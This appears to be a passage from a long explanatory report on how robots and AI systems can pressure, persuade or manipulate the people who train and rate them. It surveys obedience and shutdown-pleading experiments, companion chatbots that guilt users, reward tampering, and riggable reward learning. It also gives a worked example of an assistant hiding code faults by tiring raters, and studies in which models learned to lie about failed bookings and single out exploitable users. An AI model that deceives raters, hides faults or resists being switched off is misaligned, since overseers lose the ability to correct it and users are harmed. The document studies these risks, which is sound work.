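In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people rename computer files by hand, changing .jpg to .png over and over. They told participants that the work would produce examples for a machine-learning system, which needed as many as possible, so participants believed they were doing a job much like a paid rater's. The researchers also told them three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

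The experimenter in the room was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot with a childlike voice, for the other half. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes how the experimenter responded when someone tried to quit. The experimenter had four prompts, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, and moved on to the next one if the person insisted. The first was "Please Continue. We need more data." The second was that there still wasn't enough data, the third that it was essential to continue, and the fourth that the experiment required it. Participants could leave if they still insisted after the fourth prompt. If they gave in but tried to quit again later, the experimenter started again from the first prompt.

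With the actor, 86% of participants kept renaming files until the session ended after 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. The 80 minutes include the work people did before they first asked to stop, so the prompts added less than 80 minutes of work. Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, but they had carried on anyway.

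A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot and improvised some of its replies, according to passages from the paper quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The researchers note that participants may have seen a person as the real authority behind the robot.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a later series of experiments in which about half of participants again kept going for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and apparent autonomy made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people's view of the robot's authority matters more. In a training centre, the employer can give the robot that authority by telling operators to continue until it says it has enough data.

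*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tested robots as coaches. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and could move on to a test once they felt ready. The first four times they tried to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising. The fourth time, it told them that their performance was sufficient but that further practice was "absolutely essential". The scores on the screen, which the researchers had made up, also showed that participants were good enough to pass. The fifth attempt ended the practice, and the researchers then revealed that there was no test.

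The table shows the average time between the first and fifth attempts to move on. The modified Roomba was a small disc-shaped vacuum robot with a camera on top, and Baxter was a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall.

| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 US Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
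| Baxter | Not used | 7.8 minutes |

Participants practised for about nine minutes before first trying to move on, and those with a robot coach roughly doubled that time. Each prompt from a robot was followed by a little over two minutes of extra work on average, compared with five to seven minutes for a prompt from a person. Participants with a robot coach found the vehicles about as accurately as those with a human coach. The differences between the robots weren't statistically significant, so a big robot was apparently no harder to refuse than a robot vacuum cleaner. The cadets, whose training emphasizes following orders, gave the robots about as much time as the civilians did.

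Half of the civilians saw their coach only on a video screen. They continued for about 12 minutes on average, compared with 16 for those whose coach was in the room, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Working remotely to stay out of a robot's reach may therefore reduce this kind of pressure on a trainer only a little.

Nobody practised without a coach for comparison, so some of the extra ten minutes may have come from people's own wish to do well on a difficult test. A pop-up window with the same four sentences might also have worked as well as a robot. Software ran these robots without a hidden operator, but it gave everyone the same prompts, however well they performed.

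A robot can also get people to work without any pressure. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, told 44 students that the experiment was over and left each one waiting for course credit. A wheeled table then drove in carrying a tablet showing an invitation to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The table didn't speak, and the students could stop after every 25 questions. Of the 44, 32 picked up the tablet. Students who got a 95 cm table averaged 133 questions, and those who got a 132 cm version averaged 81 (p = 0.05).

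The researcher had left the room, so complying was less like obeying an experimenter. But the students were still in a laboratory and hadn't yet received their credit. They said they had wanted to help or were curious, and those motives may not last when a robot makes the same request every day.

### Robots that show emotion while they learn

A learning robot can also affect its teacher by reacting to its own success or failure. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to demonstrate dances to a robot that appeared to copy them. After each demonstration, the robot received an accuracy score, and the person decided whether to show it that dance again. One group heard the robot respond to its scores with fitting emotions, another with emotions that often didn't fit, and a third with apathetic remarks.

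People whose robot expressed fitting emotions demonstrated the dances significantly more often and more accurately than those in the other two groups. Better demonstrations help a robot that is learning, so emotional display isn't always manipulation. But the researchers had fixed this robot's dancing and scores in advance, so the extra demonstrations taught it nothing, and the teachers had no way of knowing that.

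In an experiment in Delft, the robot's emotions depended on what it was actually learning. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, had 61 people teach a Nao the names of three colours. The person named a colour, the robot lit up its eyes in red, green or blue, and the person told it whether that was right. After each step, the learning algorithm calculated how much better or worse things had gone than it had predicted:

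TD = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

TD stands for temporal difference. As in HIL-SERL, r is the reward just received, Q is the predicted future reward and γ determines how much later rewards count. If the robot's prediction for lighting its eyes red was 0.1 and the result was worth 1, TD was 0.9. When TD was above 0.2, the robot struck a joyful pose and said something like "Hooray". When it was below −0.2, the robot expressed distress. Before asking for the next colour, the robot expressed hope or fear, depending on whether the largest change the software predicted was a gain or a loss.

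One group taught a robot that showed no emotion, another taught an emotional robot, and a third taught an emotional robot that also said which colour it hoped for or feared. The robot needed about the same number of rounds in each group, and people chose colours similarly. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the unemotional one.

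Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such emotions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. That is too confident, because a study with groups of about 20 could easily miss a moderate effect. The experiment also gave people little chance to do anything extra. It ended once the robot had learned the colours, whereas Leyzberg and colleagues' participants could choose to repeat a dance. The software based the reward on whether the colour was correct, so a teacher who felt sorry for the robot couldn't have raised its reward by calling a wrong colour right. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens themselves think the task was too easy, and point out that the robot's fear of a colour gave the teacher no reason to do anything differently, since the robot still had to learn that colour.

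In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots*, Hsieh and Cross (2022) at the University of Glasgow tested whether people treat a robot more or less generously when it shows sadness or anger. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. For example, each might get £7 if both cooperate and £1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets £10.

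Sixty people played repeatedly against a robot without emotions, and then against a sad one and an angry one. The researchers expected cooperative people to treat the sad robot more kindly and competitive people to take advantage of it, but found neither effect. People who cooperated with the unemotional robot also cooperated more with the emotional ones. People who recognized the emotions correctly tended to cooperate less overall, so a failure to notice the emotions doesn't seem to explain the result.

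This is useful evidence that not every sad robot makes people kinder. But unlike being kind in this game, pressing thumbs up carries no risk of loss for a rater, so a sad robot could fail to win cooperation and still get better ratings than it deserves. None of these three experiments measured whether that happens.

### Robots that object to orders

A trainer has to be able to stop a robot or make it do something else. In Horstmann and colleagues' *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), 85 people, most of them students, planned a week's activities with a Nao robot and then answered its questions about their preferences. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared of the dark.

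Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot didn't object. When the researchers asked these 14 people why, eight said they felt sorry for the robot, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and three said they left it on simply because they had the choice. Leaving the robot on did no harm, so the result doesn't show that people would leave on a robot that was about to hurt someone.

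Those who did try to switch the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if it objected and 4.7 seconds if it didn't. The delay came mainly from people whose robot had been businesslike until then. They waited 14.4 seconds on average, while those whose robot had joked and talked about itself waited 6.2. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden emotional outburst from a machine-like robot confused people. If so, the delay should shrink once a trainer has heard the same plea a few times. But people who had chatted with the friendlier robot liked it more, and liking it more was associated with more stress afterwards.

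Participants in the experiment also had trouble shutting the robot down, which required holding a button on it. Of the 71 who tried, only 36 succeeded at the first attempt, and eight needed between four and seven attempts. Eleven needed help from the experimenter. For a trainer, a stop button that works at the first press is probably more important than a robot that doesn't plead.

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz studied a robot's objections to an order rather than to being shut down. Students at Tufts University told a Nao robot to knock down three towers of drink cans. Beforehand, the robot had appeared to finish building the red tower and said how proud it was. In one version, it protested when told to knock that tower down, first saying that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it. At the third command it begged, knelt and made sobbing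 noises. At the fourth it walked slowly towards the tower with its head down.

All 10 people whose robot didn't protest had it knock down the red tower, compared with 6 of the 10 whose robot protested. The difference was barely significant. In a second group, 8 of 13 people spared the tower according to the paper's results, though its discussion implies 7. In a third group, where a different robot protested on the builder's behalf, 7 of 14 spared it. The protest seems to have mattered more than whether the protesting robot had built the tower.

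Sparing the tower was easy because the instructions only required people to knock down one tower. Someone correcting a robot's work may not have that choice. The protest also made people less comfortable giving the order, with an average comfort rating of 5.0 out of 9, compared with 8.5 when the robot obeyed quietly. A trainer who has to give such orders all day could find the discomfort wearing even if they never give in.

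Briggs and Scheutz hoped to find a way for robots to talk people out of unethical orders. They acknowledge that the same displays of protest and distress can upset people or steer them towards harm. A complete ban on objections is a poor safeguard, because a robot should be able to warn a trainer that a command will bring its arm down on someone's foot. The robot can describe the danger without sobbing or otherwise showing distress.

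The experimenter's wishes probably matter too. The loudspeaker announcement left the choice to the participants. In an earlier study by Christoph Bartneck, a scientist insisted that people switch off a cat-like robot as it begged for its life, and they all eventually did, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. In Manitoba, the robot asked for what the researchers had already said they wanted. The robots and instructions differed too much for a precise comparison, but a trainer will probably find it easier to ignore a robot's plea if their employer has clearly told them to stop the robot whenever they have doubts.

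### Children who agreed with the robots

Children may need more protection than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. People look at a line and say which of three others is the same length. The correct answer is obvious, but in 12 of 18 rounds everyone else in the group first gives the same wrong answer.

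Sixty adults were asked to choose the correct line out of three, either alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. In rounds where the other people gave wrong answers, adults sitting with them made significantly more mistakes than those who did the task alone. Adults sitting with the robots didn't. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at their school, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots made significantly more mistakes, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. Of these mistakes, 74% matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched it about half the time, since two of the three lines were wrong in each round.

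The experiment had no group of children sitting with other people, so it can't show whether robots influence children less than classmates do. An adult had brought the robots into the school and asked for their answers, so the children may also have been deferring to that adult. Vollmer and colleagues reply that real robots will also belong to someone and could pass on that person's influence. This is a fair point, particularly for a robot that a teacher has approved for the classroom.

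A toy that learns from a child's ratings could therefore receive approval for its mistakes. If it confidently gives a wrong answer and asks whether that was right, some children will agree, and the wrong answer will then be labelled correct in the training data. The adults' resistance is reassuring, but they were judging something they could see, and raters often have to judge answers that are harder to check.

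### Companion chatbots that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to chatbots in six popular apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic that made leaving harder, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

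The researchers tested such responses in experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye up to fourteenfold. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Most people write little or nothing after an ordinary goodbye, so even a few more messages can produce an increase that large. Some of those messages may have been complaints.

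This counts as pressure here because it makes leaving more burdensome. The evidence comes from products people already use, so it shows a present risk better than a laboratory robot's script does, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour. A developer might have asked for it, the model might have learned it from human conversations in its training data, or training on users' responses might have encouraged it.

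A user of such an app is also a trainer if the company uses their ratings or the length of their chats to update the model. A company that counted every message after a goodbye as a success would reward the chatbot for annoying people. It could avoid this by excluding everything after the user's first goodbye from the training data.

### How persuasive current AI is

The robots in these experiments mostly repeated a few fixed sentences, but current language models can answer each objection a person raises. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more worrying for trainers because it shows that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report.

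Slow, hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

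Part of the gap could come from different amounts of exposure, since the covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, while the open one could devote a whole conversation to it. The experiment does suggest that people can use a biased chatbot for two months without their views on a policy changing much, but it doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker.

Rating an answer has more in common with the open conversation, because the rater reads the answer's own case, often with reasons, just before scoring it. The persuasion also has to last only until the rater submits a score, whereas political persuasion has to last until an election to have much effect. Raters may be better able to resist persuasion, though, because they can run code or look up a factual claim. No such test settles whether an economic policy is a good idea.

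Researchers also set up the AI systems in both studies to persuade, so the results show how much current models can sway a rater, not how often a model trained on ratings would do so without instructions. Companies can still act on the difference between 1 point and 21. Their priority should be giving raters the time and tools to check a persuasive answer before scoring it. They should worry less about whether months of exposure are slowly changing raters' opinions.

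## Why an agent can gain by influencing its trainer

In most of those experiments, researchers wrote the robot's lines or told the chatbot to persuade. But a system can also gain from influencing people when nobody has asked it to. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point whenever its owner calls the floor clean. It can earn the point by mopping, or with less work by asking the owner only when the room is too dark for them to see the dirt.

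### Two routes from an action to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such problems with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain from causing an event only if its actions can bring the event about and the event raises its reward. On the diagram, a chain of arrows then runs from an action, through the event, to the reward. The designer has this chain in mind:

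action → state of the world → reward

The robot mops, the floor gets clean and the reward goes up. But when people's feedback trains the reward function, there is another chain:

action → person → feedback → reward function → reward

Everitt and colleagues leave out the two middle steps of this chain, which show where the trainer is involved. An agent engages in feedback tampering when it influences the person to change their feedback, and thereby changes the goal it learns. An agent can also tamper with the stored reward directly, by changing the program or the numbers in memory that determine it.

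*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI system's reward to a fish that a person hands to a bear. The bear's task is to perform a trick, but it could also try to influence the trainer by begging, or bypass the trainer by grabbing the fish. A company can guard against grabbing by restricting access to the memory that holds the reward. This doesn't protect a rater from the agent's influence, because the agent has to show the rater its work to get a rating.

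Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering with a small grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Even without the tiles, it could gain by walking around the user to avoid the correction. A robot that did its riskiest work during its supervisor's breaks would avoid correction in a similar way.

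An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing it, for example by covering a camera with a picture of a clean floor. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. But when a person is watching through that camera, the picture misleads them too, and their feedback becomes wrong.

Everitt and colleagues count an agent's influence on feedback as tampering only if it breaks a condition the user relies on, such as the agent not avoiding the user. An honest explanation that raises a score therefore doesn't count as tampering.

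The diagrams also can't prove that an agent can gain by influencing its trainer, because the arrows show only what might affect what. If a rater gives the same score however tired they are, the agent gains nothing by tiring them, even if a chain of arrows runs through the rater. But if no chain runs through the trainer, the agent can't gain by influencing them.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

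*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can steer what it learns without changing anyone's mind. In the paper's example, a child wants to know which career to pursue and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. The child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because success as a banker is easier. The child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor, so it asks its mother.

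The child is choosing the answer while appearing to learn what it should do. A coding assistant could do the same by finding out which of two reviewers is more lenient and sending all its work to that one.

To define the problem precisely, let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let R be a possible reward function. A reward-learning process gives a probability P(R | h) for each reward function after each history. The process is uninfluenceable if

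P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

where w is a possible world and Σ means adding up over all of them. In words, the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, and the history serves only as evidence about that. If the child knows that its parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.

Riggability depends on averages. Let E(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with after history h, weighted by their probabilities. For a policy π, the expected result of learning is

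Σ P(h | π) × E(h)

this time adding up over all histories. The process is unriggable if this result is the same for every policy, from any point in the process onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. With the parents who disagree, asking the mother always leads to the banker's reward function and asking the father always leads to the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career turns out to be right.

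| | If banker is the right career | If doctor is the right career |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But asking the mother makes banker the right career, with a reward of 9, while asking the father makes doctor the right career, with a reward of 1. The agent therefore asks the mother, accepting a guaranteed loss of 1 to get the answer with the higher reward. If that loss represented an hour of a rater's time, the agent would use up the hour even though doing so was worse in both columns.

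Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a loss. For any riggable process, it is possible to change the reward functions, while keeping the structure of the learning process the same, so that the agent would accept one.

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent can get its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

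The average does not show the link between the side the agent plays and the result it is rewarded for. A coding assistant could exploit a similar link to raise its scores by sending easy work to strict raters and hard work to lenient ones, without changing how much work each rater handles.

An uninfluenceable process is safer, but an agent could still gain by pressuring its trainer. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could, for example, forcefully interrogate a person to learn their preferences faster. Uninfluenceable processes are also hard to build. Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on the answer a parent would have given under a fixed policy, which worked in a small grid world. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Online training usually allows such changes, so its designers should assume that the agent can influence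 what it learns.

### When tiring a rater pays

The cost of influencing a person often comes before the benefit. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that is worthwhile. A coding assistant can submit honest work, which earns 0, or work with a hidden fault, which earns +1 if the rater misses the fault and −2 if the rater catches it. An alert rater catches 90% of the faults and a tired one catches 30%. The average reward for a fault is

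- with an alert rater: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7
- with a tired rater: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = +0.1

Hiding faults pays only if the rater catches fewer than a third of them. Suppose the assistant can tire the rater with one exhausting answer, which costs it 0.5. From then on, it earns an average of 0.1 per answer by hiding faults. With γ as the discount factor on later rewards, the total value of tiring the rater is

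−0.5 + 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −0.5 + 0.1γ/(1 − γ)

This is positive only if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. At 0.8 the assistant loses 0.1, at 0.9 it gains 0.4, and at 0.99 it gains 9.4. For a myopic agent, γ is 0, so only the immediate loss of 0.5 counts, and the agent never gains by tiring the rater.

The formula assumes that the rater never recovers. If γ is 0.9, the assistant must give a tired rater eight answers to make up for the one that exhausted them, so replacing the rater after seven removes the gain. Without discounting, replacing the rater after five answers is enough. A real company would need to measure how many faults its raters catch at different points in a shift.

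A myopic agent gains nothing by causing fatigue, but it can still gain by exploiting fatigue that's already there. If the rater is already tired after a long day, work with a hidden fault immediately earns 0.1 more than honest work.

Some kinds of influence also benefit the agent immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click right away, but users lose trust later. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click therefore recommends clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored training its recommendations over longer periods.

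Looking further ahead also gives an agent more time to gain from changing someone, so no time horizon is safe for every task. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which the agent can change a person permanently. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than any the agent could get without it, then over a long enough period the agent gets more reward by making the change. The permanently tired rater is such a case, because 0.1 per answer is more than 0.

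### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

An agent may never learn a behaviour that would benefit it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the agent would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the agent actually behaves that way.

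The assistant can learn to tire raters only if it tries an exhausting answer, can hide a fault from a tired person, and is rewarded for this often enough to affect training. In the example, individual results of +1 and −2 vary so much that it would take about 750 ratings to distinguish the average gain of 0.1 clearly from chance. A robot with one owner would probably never learn this, but a chatbot with millions of users could collect that many ratings in minutes.

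Recent experiments show that models differ in how closely they follow whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that an automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

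| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late. This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. It doesn't show that the model tried to change a grader's judgement, and the grader was software, not a person. But a model that keeps track of what earns approval has one of the abilities it would need to influence a rater.

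This dependence doesn't always develop. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to offer a possible explanation for such differences. In the model, reasoning about the grader spreads if it earns more reward than ordinary task skills do, or if the system gets better at it faster. More varied training also helps it spread, because it can be useful in many tasks, while a trick learned for one task may not work in the next. But a system can also learn which actions score well without representing the idea of reward. The paper warns against taking the model's details too seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training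 pressures make a trait more common.

Training can also spread a trait that earns no reward by itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany high quality still became more common, and one that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. So if better answers tend to be longer, training on quality could lengthen answers and tire raters more, even if tiring them never raised a score.

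### How repeated selection can favour influence

Making an agent myopic may not remove the long-term gain from influence if developers also keep choosing the best-scoring versions of it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now but raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that never does averages −0.5. As with tiring the rater, the loss comes before the gain, so a myopic agent should never cooperate.

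Myopic agents trained in the ordinary way almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn side by side. At regular intervals, software replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but cooperation often became common, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

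Agents that happened to cooperate got better results on their next step. The software compared agents using results that earlier actions had affected, so the cooperating agents scored higher and the software copied them. This process favoured the long-term strategy without any individual agent needing to plan ahead.

Agents behaved similarly in some runs without any selection. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher whatever it did next. Q-learning partly credited those higher rewards to the current action. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, and developers have to test for it.

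The researchers also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and that readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, this training caused extra change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers assumed how readers react, the simulation can't show how much a real recommender changes its readers. It does show that selecting for accuracy can also select for making people more predictable.

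A company could create the same pressure by running ten versions of a chatbot with separate groups of raters and copying the highest-scoring version each month. If one version happened to write exhausting answers, its raters would miss more faults and its score could rise. If the versions rotated among the raters instead, a version that tired a rater would bear the disadvantage of doing so, while the next version would benefit from the rater missing more faults.

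When Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of rotation, it greatly reduced cooperation in the simple game but didn't work well in the simulated recommender. A company that selects among versions should therefore also check how each version affects its raters, for example by planting known faults and comparing how many each version's raters catch.

### Whose preferences count when preferences change

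A rested rater can recheck the code and confirm that it had a fault, but influence is harder to judge when it changes what a person values. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but at the start this outcome would have horrified her.

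Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their reward function gives an event a value for each state of mind, R_θ(event), whereas an ordinary one gives it a single value, R(event). The agent's actions can change θ.

In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one earns a reward of −100 because Bob doesn't want to see it. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns +100, and the system's total reward is positive from the third step onwards. Bob's original self would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his later self would want it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which self's preferences to use.

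Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The agent can gain by changing the person |
| The person's at the end | The agent can change the person first and get their approval afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The agent may hold the person to preferences they have outgrown |
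| The judgement the person would have had without the AI | The agent gives up on helping the person improve on that, and can still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, counting only the immediate reward | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
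| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every self the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to judging by the person's view at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Unless developers take special measures, a model can gain by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

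Using the person's original preferences can fail too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, even if he later starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

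These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help each other acceptably without settling such questions. Much of a rater's work, such as checking code or dates, doesn't raise these questions.

The problem is most serious for systems that work with people's beliefs and feelings over a long time, such as companion or therapy chatbots. Some influence is welcome, since people go to therapy to change. A company could try to separate good changes from bad ones by telling users how the system influenced them and asking whether they approve. That would reveal influence that works only while hidden. It wouldn't help in Alice's case, because she endorses the change at the end, so the company would still have to decide whether her first request should count.

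## Experiments in which models learned to mislead or exploit raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a reward similar to the one in the thought experiment about Alice and her soothing assistant. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training, to collect thumbs up from users. It learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and agree with extreme political views. The users were other language models, so nobody was harmed, but the experiment doesn't show how often real people would give such ratings.

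### Training on thumbs up from simulated users

In each round of training, the current version of the model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. Software kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped improving. KTO suits this data because it needs only a thumbs up or down for a single answer, not a comparison between two.

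Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening prompts, which covered 28 sub-environments such as theft and substance abuse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in one setting, where it wasn't realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini replaced it.

| Setting | Opening prompts | What earned good ratings | What the model learned | Type of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage violence, theft or drug use | Flattery and manipulation |
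| Booking help | 12,800 | Hiding the failure of the booking tool | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | Deception and manipulation |
| Advice on an action | 25,600 | Getting the user to try something harmful that they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks | Deception by omission |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Flattery |

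In the booking setting, a user asked for something like a flight, and the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error. A real traveller might press thumbs up and not discover the missing ticket until they reached the airport.

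The advice setting is the least realistic. Its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this isn't true of users in general, but argue that a model could learn to identify the people most likely to enjoy something harmful at first.

Nobody showed the model how to do any of this. At the start it behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, and it could find better-rated answers only through random variation in its answers. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, probably because answers slightly softer on drug use got slightly better ratings, which made them more common, and the next round's variations started from there. Google's Gemma-2 models also learned harmful behaviour, including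 the largest, which has more than three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the Llama model.

### Singling out the users who can be exploited

In the first tests, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for bookings, since no user could see the error, but many people who talk to a chatbot about their drug problem would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent-minded and rated such encouragement badly.

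Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned this even when the gameable users weren't described as gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. In a group of 100 users, 98 rate sensible advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and the other two do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. To earn the full 1.00, a model must give each group the response it rates highly. That raises the average by only 0.04 over giving everyone sensible advice, but it raises the score by 2 points in every conversation with the two exploitable users. A model that can recognize those conversations therefore gets a clear signal to give harmful encouragement in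 them.

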